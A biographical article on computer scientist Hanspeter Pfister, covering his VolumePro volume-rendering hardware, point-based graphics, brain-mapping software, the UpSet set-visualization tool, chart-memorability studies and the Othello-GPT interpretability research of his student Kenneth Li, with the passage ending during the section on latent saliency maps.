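# Hanspeter Pfister: from graphics hardware at Mitsubishi Electric to visual computing and language-model interpretability at Harvard

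## Education and graphics hardware at Mitsubishi Electric, to 2007

Hanspeter Pfister (born 1964) is a Swiss computer scientist and a professor at Harvard University, where he leads the Visual Computing Group. Visual computing combines computer graphics, computer vision and data visualization, and Harvard's profile *Hanspeter Pfister* describes his work as lying at the intersection of those fields. He first became known for a graphics chip that drew medical scans in real time on a PC. Much later he turned to neural networks. A neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a sentence, into an output by passing numbers through layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the results and applies a fixed function to the sum. Training sets the weights. The numbers that the units compute between input and output are called activations, and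 Pfister's later work on language models examines what they represent.

Pfister trained as an electrical engineer. He received his master's degree from ETH Zurich in 1991 and his doctorate in computer science from the State University of New York at Stony Brook in 1996, according to a notice from Harvard's engineering school, *Hanspeter Pfister is a co-winner of 2009 Petra T. Shattuck Award* (2009). His adviser at Stony Brook was Arie Kaufman. Kaufman had started the Cube project in 1982 to build special-purpose machines for volume rendering, according to the Stony Brook Visualization Laboratory's *Project Overview*. Pfister began working on the third of these machines in 1992.

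### Ray casting, step by step

Most computer graphics draws objects as surfaces made of triangles, but a CT scanner produces a three-dimensional grid of density readings. Each sample point in the grid is a voxel, and volume rendering makes an image directly from the voxels, without first building surfaces. One advantage, Pfister (2004) wrote in *Hardware-Accelerated Volume Rendering*, is that nobody has to segment the data first by deciding which voxels belong to the same object. Weak and fuzzy structures also show up well.

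Ray casting is the most common way to do this. The program sends a ray from each image pixel into the volume and takes samples at even intervals along it. The samples rarely land exactly on a voxel, so the program interpolates between neighboring voxels. In one dimension, a point a quarter of the way from a voxel of value 100 to one of value 200 gets the value 125. Trilinear interpolation does the same along all three axes, which gives a weighted average of the eight surrounding voxels.

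Next the program estimates the gradient at each sample, which is how steeply and in which direction the density changes there. Along each axis, it subtracts the value on one side of the sample from the value on the other. A steep gradient usually marks a boundary, such as the one between muscle and bone, and its direction shows which way the boundary faces.

A lookup table called the transfer function then gives each sample a color and an opacity. A radiologist might make soft tissue faint and red, and bone solid and white. The same scan looks very different with another table, and finding a good one takes trial and error, so users want to see the effect of each change immediately. The program then shades the sample by treating the gradient as the direction a surface faces and calculating how much light that surface would reflect toward the viewer.

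Finally it composites the samples, from front to back, into one pixel. If C and A are the color and opacity accumulated so far, and c and α those of the next sample, the update is

C_new = C + (1 − A) · α · c
A_new = A + (1 − A) · α

If the first sample along a ray has opacity 0.3 and the second has opacity 0.5, the first lets 70% of the light through. The second therefore contributes 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35 of its color, and the total opacity A rises to 0.65. Once A is close to 1, nothing further back along the ray is visible.

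The arithmetic is simple, but a PC of the 1990s could not do it fast enough. A volume of 256 × 256 × 256 voxels needs nearly 17 million samples per frame at one sample per voxel. If the program fetches eight voxels per sample, 30 frames a second requires about four billion memory reads a second. The reads also don't follow the order in which the data is stored, because rays cross it at arbitrary angles. *The VolumePro Real-Time Ray-Casting System*, a 1999 paper by Pfister, Hardenbergh and colleagues, reports that the fastest software method of the time reached 1.1 frames a second on a 150 MHz processor, after 65 seconds of preparation. Because of that preparation, users could not immediately see the effect of changing a setting. Ordinary software took a minute or more per frame, according to Glaskowsky's 1998 trade article *VolumePro Takes New Approach to 3D*.

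### Cube-3 and Cube-4

Memory access was the first obstacle. A memory module delivers one voxel at a time, so reading a row of n voxels from a single module takes n turns. The Cube machines spread the voxels over n modules, storing the voxel with coordinates (x, y, z) in module (x + y + z) mod n. Only one coordinate changes along a row parallel to an axis, so the row's n voxels are in n different modules and the machine can read them all at once. Kaufman's first two prototypes already used this rule, but they could draw a volume only from a fixed set of directions.

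Cube-3 removed that restriction. *Cube-3* (Pfister, Kaufman and Chiueh, 1994) describes a machine that fetches a slanted plane of voxels row by row and shifts each row sideways so that the viewing rays in that plane line up. It then processes all the samples on one ray simultaneously, and a tree of small processors combines them into one finished pixel per clock cycle. The shifting requires a very fast bus connecting every memory module to every processing unit. For 512 × 512 × 512 voxels, the bus would have been 512 bits wide, with a clock possibly above 100 MHz, and Pfister and his colleagues called it the main technological challenge. They estimated a speed of about 30 frames a second; they had simulated the machine but not yet built it.

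Cube-4, the subject of Pfister's dissertation, eliminated the bus by changing which samples are processed in parallel. Cube-3 had processed all the samples of a single ray together, while Cube-4 processes neighboring samples within a slice of the volume, which belong to many different rays. Neighboring samples need neighboring voxels, so each pipeline exchanges data only with nearby pipelines. When a ray shifts sideways from one slice to the next, its partially computed pixel moves at most three pipelines over.

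Pfister and Kaufman (1996), in *Cube-4*, therefore give a simple formula for speed. With p pipelines, a clock frequency f and n voxels along each side, the machine draws p · f / n³ frames a second. Thirty-two pipelines at 33 MHz come to 63 frames a second for 256 × 256 × 256 voxels, which matches their simulation. The hardware they ran was much slower. With five pipelines on a reconfigurable machine at Hewlett-Packard, clocked at 0.25 MHz, it took 1.5 seconds to draw 128 × 128 × 128 voxels. This test showed that the flow of data worked, but the real-time figures came from simulation and calculation.

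### VolumePro

In 1996 Mitsubishi Electric licensed the Stony Brook technology, according to Diagnostic Imaging's *Mitsubishi soups up graphics board to bring 3-D volume rendering to PCs* (1999). Pfister joined Mitsubishi Electric Research Laboratories (MERL) in Cambridge, Massachusetts, the same year. Cube-4 needed too many chips, too many pins between them and too much on-chip storage for a low-cost product. A Mitsubishi team that included Pfister reworked it into a lower-cost design called EM-Cube, and VolumePro was the commercial version. The team gave up Cube-4's open-ended scalability to fit four pipelines on a single chip, the vg500. Pfister, the chief architect, announced it in October 1998 and wrote the 1999 paper with four Mitsubishi colleagues. The card went into production in June 1999 at around $3,000.

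VolumePro casts its rays from the base plane, the face of the volume most nearly parallel to the picture. The chip reads every voxel exactly once per frame, in slices parallel to that face and row by row within each slice. Interpolation requires voxels from two adjacent slices, and the gradient requires values from the slices before and after, so the chip holds recent values in buffers sized to output each one in the clock cycle when it is needed. Another buffer holds unfinished rays until the next slice. The resulting picture lies on the base plane and looks skewed, so a separate, ordinary graphics card warps it into its final shape, with a slight loss of quality.

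Memory chips of the period were fastest when read at consecutive addresses. VolumePro therefore stores voxels in blocks of 2 × 2 × 2 and reads each block in one burst. It spreads the blocks over four memory modules by the old Cube rule, now applied to block coordinates.

The stated speed of 30 frames a second follows from these choices. A volume of 256 × 256 × 256 has 16,777,216 voxels, so rendering it 30 times a second means processing 503 million voxels a second. Four pipelines at 125 MHz, each accepting one voxel per cycle, process 500 million, which gives 29.8 frames a second. Finer sampling lowered the frame rate in proportion, so taking three samples instead of one cut it to a third.

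On-chip memory was the tightest constraint. The whole chip had about two million bits, while one slice of 256 × 256 twelve-bit values takes up about 786,000, and gradient estimation alone needs to buffer two slices. The designers therefore made the chip process the volume in sections 32 voxels wide, which cuts each slice buffer to an eighth of its size. At the right-hand edge of each section, the chip writes the intermediate values needed for the next section to external memory, then reads them back when it starts that section. Sectioning changes only the order of the calculation, so no seams appear in the image.

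Pfister and colleagues acknowledged the card's limits and blamed some of them on a tight production schedule. The card drew only parallel projections, without perspective, and could not combine triangles and voxels in one scene. It accepted only single density values of 8 or 12 bits on a rectilinear grid. Because it assigned colors after interpolation, it could not directly draw a volume that other software had segmented into tissue types, a limitation that matters in medicine. It had to process volumes with more than 256 voxels along a side in blocks. Even so, no comparable product was available at its price, and in 2000 Mitsubishi Electric gave Pfister its President's Award for the card.

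### What became of the card

Mitsubishi disclosed a successor, VolumePro 1000, in October 1999. It was to process a billion samples a second and render surfaces inside the volume, so that surgeons could see a planned artificial hip within a CT scan. Mitsubishi was then the only vendor of a volume-rendering accelerator for PCs (Glaskowsky, 1999, *VolumePro 1000 Expands 3D Vision*).

Mitsubishi left the business before the new card, the VolumePro 1000, shipped. In February 2001 the medical-imaging company TeraRecon announced that it was buying the VolumePro unit. Steve Sandy, who had handled business development for the unit at Mitsubishi, said in Diagnostic Imaging's *TeraRecon acquires Real Time Visualization from Mitsubishi Electric* (2001) that the reason was that much of the unit's chip work was of no use elsewhere in the company. TeraRecon planned to show the card at a radiology meeting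 that November, according to AuntMinnie's *TeraRecon introduces 3-D volume-rendering hardware* (2001), and Pfister gives 2002 as the year of release. The new card did support perspective and pre-segmented data, and it no longer needed the final warp.

By then ordinary graphics chips had become programmable. In his 2004 survey, Pfister called texture slicing on such chips the predominant hardware method. In this method, the card draws a stack of semi-transparent slices through the volume and blends them, using circuits designed for putting images on triangles. He also described the first ray caster to run on an off-the-shelf graphics card, which Stefan Roettger and colleagues had presented in 2003. His main worry about these chips was memory, because scans were growing quickly and texture slicing kept the gradients alongside the data, which typically doubled or tripled the storage. VolumePro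 computed the gradients on the fly instead.

The Visualization Toolkit (VTK), a software library that many scientific programs use, also dropped its code for the VolumePro 500's chip. Anast (2004), a user whose VolumePro 500 had stopped drawing anything, learned this from a developer in *Problem with VP500 on vtk4.5*. Fourteen years later, in *vtkVolumeRayCast\*, gone in VTK 8.1.0*, VTK developer Jhaveri (2018) described ray casting on a general graphics chip as the modern approach. Ray casting had outlasted the special-purpose chip. In 1996 Pfister and Kaufman had defended dedicated volume hardware by comparing it to triangle accelerators, which they wrote nobody would dispute were necessary. Triangle accelerators eventually became flexible enough to render volumes too.

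### Surfaces made of points

At MERL Pfister also worked on drawing solid surfaces without triangles. *Surfels*, a 2000 paper with Matthias Zwicker, Jeroen van Baar and Markus Gross, proposed building objects from surface elements, or surfels. A surfel is a point on a surface that stores its own color and orientation but not its connections to other points. This suits very detailed models, in which triangles can be smaller than a pixel and storing how they connect has little benefit.

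Bare points leave holes when the viewer moves close, and they flicker when many of them crowd into one pixel. *Surface Splatting* (2001), by the same four people with Zwicker as first author, addressed both problems by drawing each point as a soft-edged ellipse, or splat. As Pfister explains in his survey, one Gaussian (a bell-shaped curve) spreads the point's color over the gap to its neighbors, and a second blurs away detail finer than a pixel. Convolving two Gaussians gives another Gaussian, so a single formula per point applies both filters. The group extended the method to volumes by placing a three-dimensional Gaussian at each voxel, which projects to a two-dimensional Gaussian on the screen from any viewing direction. Flattening the three-dimensional Gaussian along the density gradient turns it back into a surface splat.

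3D Gaussian splatting, the technique for reconstructing scenes from photographs that became popular in 2023, uses the same core operation, projecting three-dimensional Gaussians onto the screen as ellipses and blending them in order of depth. It is therefore closer to the volume version of splatting than to surfels. Unlike the work of 2000 and 2001, it obtains its Gaussians by optimization, adjusting their positions, shapes and colors until the rendered images match the photographs.

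### Leaving Mitsubishi

Pfister stayed at MERL for 11 years and rose to associate director and senior research scientist. From 1999 he also taught computer graphics at the Harvard Extension School. He is a co-inventor on more than 50 US patents, according to *Hanspeter Pfister*, his biography on Harvard's professional-education site.

Pfister left during a dispute over MERL's purpose. In October 2006 the company fired Joseph Marks, the director of its research lab, and in June 2007 it merged that lab into product-oriented groups. Xconomy's *Upheaval at MERL* listed Pfister among at least eight researchers who had left since the firing. Marks told the reporter that managers in Japan had turned against outside licensing and collaboration, and that "the original MERL is gone." MERL's chief executive, Richard Waters, denied any disagreement over collaboration and complained that too few of the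 projects Marks approved had a chance of paying off for Mitsubishi. MERL's own history describes the change more mildly, as a merger of two labs into one with long-range research as its common goal. The Xconomy article does not quote Pfister by name or give his reasons for leaving. By the time it appeared, in the summer of 2007, he had joined the faculty of Harvard's School of Engineering and Applied Sciences and was directing visual computing research at its Initiative in Innovative Computing.

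## Harvard, brain mapping and data visualization, from 2007

Pfister began at Harvard as a Professor of the Practice, a title for faculty with a professional career outside the university. By June 2009 he was also Director of Visual Computing, according to Harvard's School of Engineering and Applied Sciences (SEAS). He still had both titles in 2010. By October 2013 he held a chair named after An Wang, the founder of the computer company Wang Laboratories. Short biographies usually date both the chair and the founding of his Visual Computing Group to 2012. That date fits the chair, but the group must have existed in some form earlier, because SEAS lists Miriah Meyer, a postdoc who left for the University of Utah in 2011, among the group's alumni.

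The October 2013 date comes from Harvard SEAS's *Hanspeter Pfister named director of the Institute for Applied Computational Science* (2013). The institute, set up in 2010, runs courses and research for scientists who need large-scale computing, and it admitted the first students to its master's program that fall. Pfister led it until 2017, according to Harvard SEAS's *Koumoutsakos joins SEAS*, although an old Harvard biography still lists him as director. His current Harvard biography says he has also served as Academic Dean of Computational Sciences and Engineering, but gives no dates. He no longer holds that post, as Harvard SEAS now lists three other people as its academic deans.

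### From brain tissue to images

The Visual Computing Group describes its aim as helping scientists understand large data sets, and some of the largest come from the brain. A nerve cell, or neuron, sends signals along a thin fiber called an axon and receives them on branching fibers called dendrites. Neurons connect at synapses, many of which sit on small outgrowths of the dendrites called spines. Connectomics maps the neurons in a piece of tissue and their connections. The thinnest fibers are too fine to see with an ordinary light microscope, so most of this work uses electron microscopes.

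Kasthuri, Hayworth and colleagues, including Pfister, mapped a tiny piece of mouse cortex in *Saturated Reconstruction of a Volume of Neocortex* (2015). They stained the tissue with heavy metals, which make cell membranes show up dark, and embedded it in plastic. A diamond knife cut it into slices 29 nanometers thick. The slices floated off the blade onto water, where a moving tape picked up about a thousand a day. The team collected 2,250 slices on about 6.5 meters of tape, cut the tape into strips and mounted the strips on silicon wafers for the microscope.

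The microscope recorded a million pixels a second, each 3 nanometers wide. The part of the tissue imaged at this resolution measured 40 × 40 × 50 micrometers, or about 300 billion voxels, 18,000 times as many as VolumePro could draw in real time. Scanning took three and a half days, and moving between slices and refocusing roughly doubled that to a week. At the same rate, a cubic millimeter would take more than two centuries.

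Software then aligns the images, because each slice lands on the tape slightly shifted, rotated or stretched. It looks for matching features in neighboring images and warps the images until the features coincide. An alignment error of even the width of a thin axon may cause the next step to join that axon to a neighbor.

### Segmentation and correction

Pfister's group worked mostly on the steps after imaging. Harvard's *Hanspeter Pfister, PhD* describes its role as segmenting, visualizing and analyzing brain images, while the laboratory of the Harvard neuroscientist Jeff Lichtman did the slicing and imaging.

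People can segment brain tissue into its cells very accurately by coloring in every outline. Two experienced tracers, working independently on the mouse tissue, agreed on which dendrite 565 of 568 spines belonged to, and they settled the other three after comparing their results. But tracing a cubic micrometer took about 15 minutes, so the 64,000 cubic micrometers that Kasthuri and colleagues considered would take 16,000 hours, or nearly two years of tracing around the clock.

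RhoANA, the group's software for automating this, first estimates the probability that each pixel lies on a cell membrane. One version used a convolutional neural network, which computes each estimate from the image patch around the pixel. The researchers trained it on small volumes that people had colored in by hand. Pixels with a low membrane probability form the cell interiors, which the membranes divide into fragments. A second program then determines which fragments belong together, both within a slice and across slices.

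In single images, RhoANA outlined 87.6% of the cell cross-sections correctly. Following cells in three dimensions is harder because errors accumulate from slice to slice. An axon that runs straight through the stack for one micrometer crosses about 34 slices. If the software linked each slice to the next correctly 99% of the time, with independent errors, it would follow the axon over that micrometer without a mistake only 0.99³⁴, or 71%, of the time. The team estimated that each cubic micrometer needed about 0.9 corrections for merge errors, in which two cells are wrongly joined, and 5.8 for split errors, in which one cell is broken into pieces. They concluded that it was premature to produce a wiring diagram without human correction.

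The group wrote Mojo and a browser version, Dojo, for that correction. Users split or join segments and check the result in 3D. At the estimated error rate, a region of 600 cubic micrometers needs about 4,000 such edits. Finding the errors takes much of the time, so Haehn, Kaynig and colleagues (2018), in *Guided Proofreading of Automatic Segmentations for Connectomics*, trained a neural network to find likely errors and propose a fix for each, which the user only has to accept or reject. Pfister was also an author of that paper.

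Once the segmentation is good enough, scientists need to find things in it. Hadwiger, Beyer, Jeong and Pfister (2012) built a volume renderer for microscope data far too large for a graphics card's memory. It casts rays as VolumePro did, but loads and assembles only the blocks of data that the rays reach. Vimo, a later tool from the group, searches the wiring diagram. The user sketches a small circuit, such as two neurons that both connect to a third, and the program searches for every instance of it.

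### Does nearness predict connection?

The 2015 project addressed whether imaging every synapse was worth the money. It would be a waste if axons simply connected to whatever dendrites they came close to, because researchers could then predict the wiring from the overall shapes of neurons, which light microscopes can show. A large European effort was already simulating cortex on roughly that assumption, which neuroscientists call Peters' rule.

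Kasthuri and colleagues tested it by reconstructing every cell fragment in three slightly overlapping cylinders around two neighboring dendrites. People traced two of the cylinders by hand and corrected RhoANA's output in the third. The cylinders totaled only 1,500 cubic micrometers but contained parts of 193 dendrites and 1,407 axons without an insulating sheath, as well as about 1,700 synapses. For each excitatory axon, the researchers recorded every spine it touched, whether or not the two formed a synapse.

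Nearness alone did not explain which axons and spines connected. Axons passed close to many spines without connecting to them, and some made several synapses on the same dendrite, more often than chance would explain. This is strong evidence against the rule for individual axons and spines, though it comes from one tiny spot in one mouse's brain.

Alan Peters' own claim was looser. He proposed that connections between *types* of cell reflect how much their axons and dendrites overlap on average, as *Mechanisms Underlying Target Selectivity for Cell Types and Subcellular Domains in Developing Neocortical Circuits* explains. An axon can skip most of the spines it touches and still fit that pattern, provided it skips them without regard to type. A later and much larger study of mouse visual cortex, *Cell-type-specific inhibitory circuitry from a connectomic census of mouse visual cortex*, found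 evidence that some inhibitory cells connect very selectively, while others seem to connect with whatever is available. Either way, overlap alone does not give the wiring diagram, so researchers have to examine the synapses.

### A cubic millimeter of human cortex

Nine years later, the mapped volume was several hundred thousand times larger. Shapson-Coe, Januszewski and colleagues (2024), in *A petavoxel fragment of human cerebral cortex reconstructed at nanoscale resolution*, mapped about a cubic millimeter of temporal cortex, which surgeons had removed to reach the source of a patient's epilepsy. The images take up 1.4 petabytes, or 1.4 million gigabytes. Google Research's *Ten years of neuroscience at Google yields maps of human brain* reports about 16,000 neurons, 32,000 supporting cells called glia and 150 million synapses in the sample, which is half the size of a grain of rice.

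Pfister had a limited part in this work. He is one of 31 authors, along with at least four current or former members of his group, and a National Science Foundation grant to him and his doctoral student Jakob Troidl paid for some of the work. The three joint first authors came from Lichtman's laboratory and Google Research, according to Health Tech World's *Google and Harvard researchers map fragment of human brain*. Google's algorithms did the main reconstruction, whereas in the 2015 work Pfister's group had supplied the software for that step.

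The group also worked on living tissue, which electron microscopy cannot image. In *Dense 4D nanoscale reconstruction of living brain tissue* (2023), Velicky, Miguel and colleagues combined a high-resolution light microscope with neural networks that clean up and segment the images, so they could watch the same structures change over time. A team at the Institute of Science and Technology Austria led the project, and Pfister and four members of his group were co-authors.

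Lichtman and Google's long-term goal is to map a whole mouse brain, which would take about a thousand times as much data again, so imaging speed matters even more than it did in 2015. One way to increase it is to use more beams. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025) describes a five-year project that will run two microscopes with 91 beams each. *SmartEM*, a paper by Meirovitch, Chandok and colleagues, including Pfister, published in Nature Methods in December 2025, describes a way to speed up imaging with a single beam. The microscope first scans everything quickly, which gives a noisy image. A neural network picks out the places where the noise would probably cause a segmentation error, and the microscope rescans only those slowly. If the slow scan takes ten times as long per pixel and a tenth of the pixels need it, imaging takes a fifth of the time it would take to scan everything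 slowly. The team reported time savings of up to about sevenfold.

SmartEM is the Visual Computing Group's main recent contribution to brain mapping. The newest papers on the group's website in 2026 are about spoken questions during sports broadcasts in extended reality, human body tracking, and geometric consistency in AI-generated video.

### UpSet

Pfister's most cited paper is *UpSet* (2014), which had 1,549 citations in the index Exaly by February 2024, compared with 870 for the mouse cortex paper. Alexander Lex, then a postdoc in the group, was the first author and wrote it with Nils Gehlenborg, Hendrik Strobelt, Romain Vuillemot and Pfister. They wanted a better way to draw overlapping sets, such as lists of genes that several species share.

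Sets are usually drawn as a Venn diagram, in which each set is a closed shape and each combination has its own region. With n sets there are 2ⁿ − 1 combinations, which is 7 for three sets, 15 for four and 1,023 for ten. Four circles can't show every combination, because they divide the page into at most 14 regions and the diagram needs 16, counting the outside. Designers can use ellipses or more complex shapes, but the regions become hard to trace, and their areas no longer correspond to the number of elements in them.

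UpSet gives each combination a line in a table and a bar for its size. Suppose a clinic records four symptoms in 100 patients:

| Fever | Cough | Headache | Rash | Patients with exactly this combination |
|:---:|:---:|:---:|:---:|:---|
| | ● | | | ███████████████ 30 |
| ● | ● | | | ████████████ 24 |
| | | ● | | ████████ 16 |
| ● | ● | ● | | ██████ 12 |
| ● | | | | ████ 8 |
| | | | ● | ███ 6 |
| ● | | | ● | ██ 4 |

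The reader can see at once that a cough alone is the most common pattern and that nobody had both a cough and a rash. A Venn diagram of the same data would need 15 regions inside the shapes, eight of them empty. UpSet leaves out the empty combinations, and a fifth symptom adds one column and a line only for each new combination found among the patients. People also compare the lengths of bars much more accurately than the areas of irregular shapes.

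One drawback is that each line counts only patients with exactly that combination, so to find everyone with both fever and cough the reader has to add two lines, 24 and 12. A two-circle Venn diagram shows that group as a single overlap. The interactive version of UpSet can do such sums by grouping lines, and it can sort and filter them when there are hundreds. For two or three sets, though, a Venn diagram is often easier, if only because most people already know how to read one.

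### Memorable charts

The group also studied which charts people remember. For *What Makes a Visualization Memorable?* (2013), Michelle Borkin, a doctoral student in the group, worked with Pfister and vision scientists at MIT to collect 2,070 charts from news sites, government reports, scientific journals and infographic sites. They labeled each chart by type, color, visual density and other features, then used 410 of them in a memory test with 261 people recruited online. Participants watched a stream of images, each shown for one second, and pressed a key whenever one repeated. The repeat came roughly a hundred images after the first showing.

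On average, people recognized a repeated chart 55% of the time and wrongly claimed to have seen a new one 13% of the time. A chart's score has to take account of both rates, since a person who presses the key at every image would recognize everything. The researchers used a standard measure from signal detection theory,

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate),

where z converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve. A score of zero means that people could not tell a chart they had seen from one they hadn't. The two averages give a score of about 1.25.

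The scores were consistent across participants. When the researchers split the participants into two halves, the halves' rankings of the charts had a correlation of 0.83. Charts with a photograph, cartoon or other recognizable object averaged 1.93, while those without one averaged 1.14. Charts with more colors or denser designs also scored higher, and unusual types such as network diagrams scored higher than plain bar and line charts. Some of these findings conflict with the advice of Edward Tufte, an influential writer on chart design, who wanted as much of a chart's ink as possible to represent data.

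But recognizing a chart doesn't mean understanding it. One second is too short to read the axes, and someone who remembers a cartoon dinosaur may remember none of the numbers next to it. According to the paper, designers should want people to remember the main point rather than the decoration. It is also uncertain which features made charts memorable, because the charts differed in many ways at once, and the infographics tended to combine pictures, bright colors and unusual layouts.

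Borkin, Bylinskii and colleagues, again with Pfister, took up the objection in a second study, *Beyond Memorability* (2015). They showed 33 people each chart for ten seconds, tracked their eye movements, and later asked them to describe what they remembered. Charts that had been memorable at a glance also conveyed their message well, and pictures did no harm if they suited the subject. Titles mattered a great deal, and people often recalled a chart's message from the title's wording. These results answer part of the objection, but they do not settle whether people had read the data, since anyone who remembers a good title can repeat its claim without having checked it against the chart.

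### Honors

Pfister's first major award at Harvard was for his earlier work on hardware. The IEEE, the international engineering society, gave him its 2010 Visualization Technical Achievement Award for "seminal technical work in real-time volume rendering," according to Harvard SEAS's *Pfister honored with Visualization Technical Achievement Award*. The committee's chair, Bill Lorensen, recalled that Pfister had "idealistic ideas about what could be implemented in hardware" as a graduate student and went on to lay the foundation for a commercial product.

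In 2019 he joined the first class of the IEEE Visualization Academy, along with his doctoral adviser, Arie Kaufman. His earlier award qualified him, because the academy drew its first members from people who had won the IEEE Computer Society's technical and career awards in visualization since 2004 (IEEE Computer Society, *Thirty Scholars Inducted into IEEE Visualization Academy*, 2019). The same year the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) made him a Fellow, a grade it reserves for about 1% of its members, for achievements in computing. The IEEE made him a Fellow from January 2023 for "contributions to computer vision applications" (IEEE, 2022), with no mention of volume rendering.

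## From visualizing neural networks to Othello-GPT, 2016 to 2023

### LSTMVis and Seq2Seq-Vis

While Pfister's group trained neural networks to segment brain tissue, some of its members also built tools for looking inside such networks. Hendrik Strobelt, a co-author of UpSet who came to Harvard as a postdoc in the group, was first author of the papers on two of these tools. His co-authors on both included Pfister, as well as Sebastian Gehrmann and Alexander Rush, who worked on language processing at Harvard.

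The earlier tool, *LSTMVis* (2016), is for long short-term memory networks (LSTMs), then the usual kind of network for text. An LSTM reads one word at a time and after each word updates its hidden state, a list of often several hundred numbers that stores what it retains of the text so far. LSTMVis plots each number's value as a line along the text. A researcher who suspects that some of these numbers record whether the text is inside parentheses can select the words between one pair of parentheses and set a threshold. The tool finds the numbers that stay above the threshold throughout the selection, then searches a large collection of text for other passages where the same numbers are high together. If nearly all of those passages are also in parentheses, the guess looks right.

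*Seq2Seq-Vis* (Strobelt, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2018) presents a tool for tracing errors in machine translation. The programs it covers encode the source sentence as numbers, decode these step by step, weigh the source words at each step, score the possible next words, and keep the best few partial translations. An error can arise at any of these five stages. Suppose a program translates the German for "he sat on the bench" as "he sat on the bank", because *Bank* means both. The tool shows the user which source words influenced each English word and which alternatives scored well. It also retrieves training examples that produced similar internal states, and if these are all about finance, the error probably began in the encoding. If "bench" was a close second, the user can select it and see how the rest of the translation changes.

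Both tools are now mainly of historical interest, because transformers, introduced in 2017, have largely replaced the networks that the tools display. Researchers still do what the tools' users did, which was to look for a human concept in a network's activations or change something inside the network to see what happened. Kenneth Li's research on Othello used both methods, with measurements in place of visual inspection. The Othello paper cites neither tool, and there is no evidence that he took the idea from them.

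### Three advisers

Li was a doctoral student at Harvard until May 2025. On his website, he lists Martin Wattenberg, Fernanda Viégas and Pfister as his advisers. Harvard SEAS also lists him as a former doctoral student in Pfister's group. Wattenberg and Viégas lead another Harvard group, the Insight + Interaction Lab, and they too started in data visualization. According to Wattenberg's profile at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, they ran the IBM lab that created Many Eyes, a public website for making charts, and later worked on machine learning at Google.

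The earliest paper that Li lists with Pfister, Wattenberg and Viégas is *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, October 2022), which introduced Othello-GPT. It gives Harvard as the affiliation of both Wattenberg and Viégas, so they had arrived by then. Li and his co-authors thanked members of both groups for early discussions. It is unclear which group Li joined first or who proposed the joint supervision. The supervisors' shared background in visualization would explain the arrangement, but this is an inference.

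Li and colleagues acknowledged a National Science Foundation (NSF) grant, IIS-1901030, without naming its holder, although they named the recipient of each fellowship and private grant. NSF numbers its proposals by fiscal year, so this one dates from 2019, when Wattenberg and Viégas were still at Google. That makes Pfister the most likely holder among the paper's three Harvard professors. The later paper on inference-time intervention acknowledges a second NSF grant, NCS-FO-2124179. Pfister probably held that one too, since its prefix belongs to a program on neural and cognitive systems, which fits his work on brain mapping.

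### Language models and probes

A language model learns to predict the next word, or part of a word, from the text that comes before it. Such models can write working code, but researchers disagree about how they do it. A model might rely on a very long list of correlations between words, or its activations might also contain a representation of the situation the text describes, called a world model. This is hard to test with ordinary text because nobody can write down the complete state of the world behind a newspaper article, but the complete state of a board game is easy to record. Shubham Toshniwal and colleagues had already trained a language model on chess moves and found that it seemed to keep track of the board, but they had not examined how its activations represented the position.

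One way to examine this is with a probe, a small classifier that predicts a chosen property from a network's activations. Researchers run the trained network on many inputs, record the activations at one layer, and pair each recording with the correct answer. They train the probe on most of these pairs, leaving the network unchanged, and test it on the rest. A linear probe computes one weighted sum of the activations for each possible answer and picks the answer with the highest sum. A nonlinear probe adds a layer of nonlinear units before these sums, so it can combine the activations in more complicated ways.

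An accurate probe shows that the activations contain the information. But the probe may have done the hard part of the computation itself, so researchers train the same kind of probe on an untrained network for comparison. The network may also not use the information. To check that, researchers change the activations while the network runs and see whether its output changes accordingly, which is called an intervention.

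### Othello-GPT

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 8 × 8 tiles. Each move must trap a straight line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs then change color. A disc can change color many times, so a list of moves doesn't directly show which player holds each tile.

Li and colleagues trained a transformer with eight layers, each producing 512 activations per move. Its vocabulary had 60 "words", one for each tile except the four occupied at the start. The model began with random weights and received only lists of moves, without the rules, a picture of the board, or any indication that tile B4 is next to C4. They trained one version on 20 million synthetic games of random legal moves and another on about 80% of 140,000 championship games.

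The researchers then checked whether the move each model rated most probable was legal. It was illegal in 0.01% of cases for the synthetic version and 5.17% for the championship version, compared with 93.29% for an untrained network. To test whether the model had memorized games, they trained a new one on 20 million games, none of which began with C5, one of the four possible first moves. This excluded a quarter of the game tree. The new model's error rate was still 0.02% on sequences absent from its training data. Different orders of moves can lead to the same position, so the training games may have included some of the test positions, but the model could not have been reproducing memorized move sequences.

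They next trained probes to say whether each tile was black, white or empty. The table gives the lowest error rate at any layer:

| Probe | Untrained network | Championship games | Synthetic games |
|:---|:---:|:---:|:---:|
| Linear | 26.7% | 23.6% | 20.4% |
| Nonlinear | 25.4% | 9.4% | 1.7% |

The linear probes were worse than their error rates suggest. About 53% of the tiles are empty, and a linear function of the moves is enough to tell which. A probe that recognized every empty tile and guessed the color of each disc would be wrong only 24% of the time. The linear probes hardly improved on that, whereas the best nonlinear probe got nearly every disc right. That probe did poorly on the untrained network, so it couldn't work out the board from just any encoding of the moves.

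### Editing the board

To find out whether the model used this information, Li and colleagues changed it. They took a position B, chose one tile, and defined a new position B′ in which that tile was different. They then adjusted the activations x until the probe read B′ instead of B, by repeating the update

x′ = x − α · ∂L(p(x), B′)/∂x

Here p(x) is the probe's reading, L is a loss that is large when the reading differs from B′, and α sets the step size. Training a probe uses the same kind of calculation, but it changes the probe's weights and keeps the activations fixed.

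A change at one layer was not enough, because later layers also use the activations for earlier moves, which still reflect the real game. In one example, the next layer turned the disc back to its original color. The researchers therefore repeated the edit at each layer from the fourth to the last.

For a new position with N legal moves, they compared those moves with the model's N most probable moves. The error was the number of illegal moves among the model's choices plus the number of legal moves missing from them. Over 1,000 positions that can occur in play, the error averaged 0.12, compared with 2.68 for the unedited model against the same altered boards. Each illegal choice counts twice because it also displaces a legal move, so 0.12 means about one wrong move in every 17 positions.

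In another 1,000 cases, the altered board could never arise in a legal game, and the average error fell from 2.59 to 0.06. This result is stronger because the model's predictions followed the rules even for positions that no training game could contain. The model must therefore apply something like the rules of Othello to the board it represents.

### Latent saliency maps

The researchers used the same edits to show which tiles influence the model's prediction of a particular move. For each tile, they recorded the move's probability p₀, flipped the tile in the represented board, and recorded the new probability p₁. The tile's score is p₀ − p₁, and they colored the board by score, from blue for low to red for high. A tile scores around zero if flipping it barely changes the move's probability, and nearly 0.12 if flipping it reduces that probability from 12% to almost nothing.

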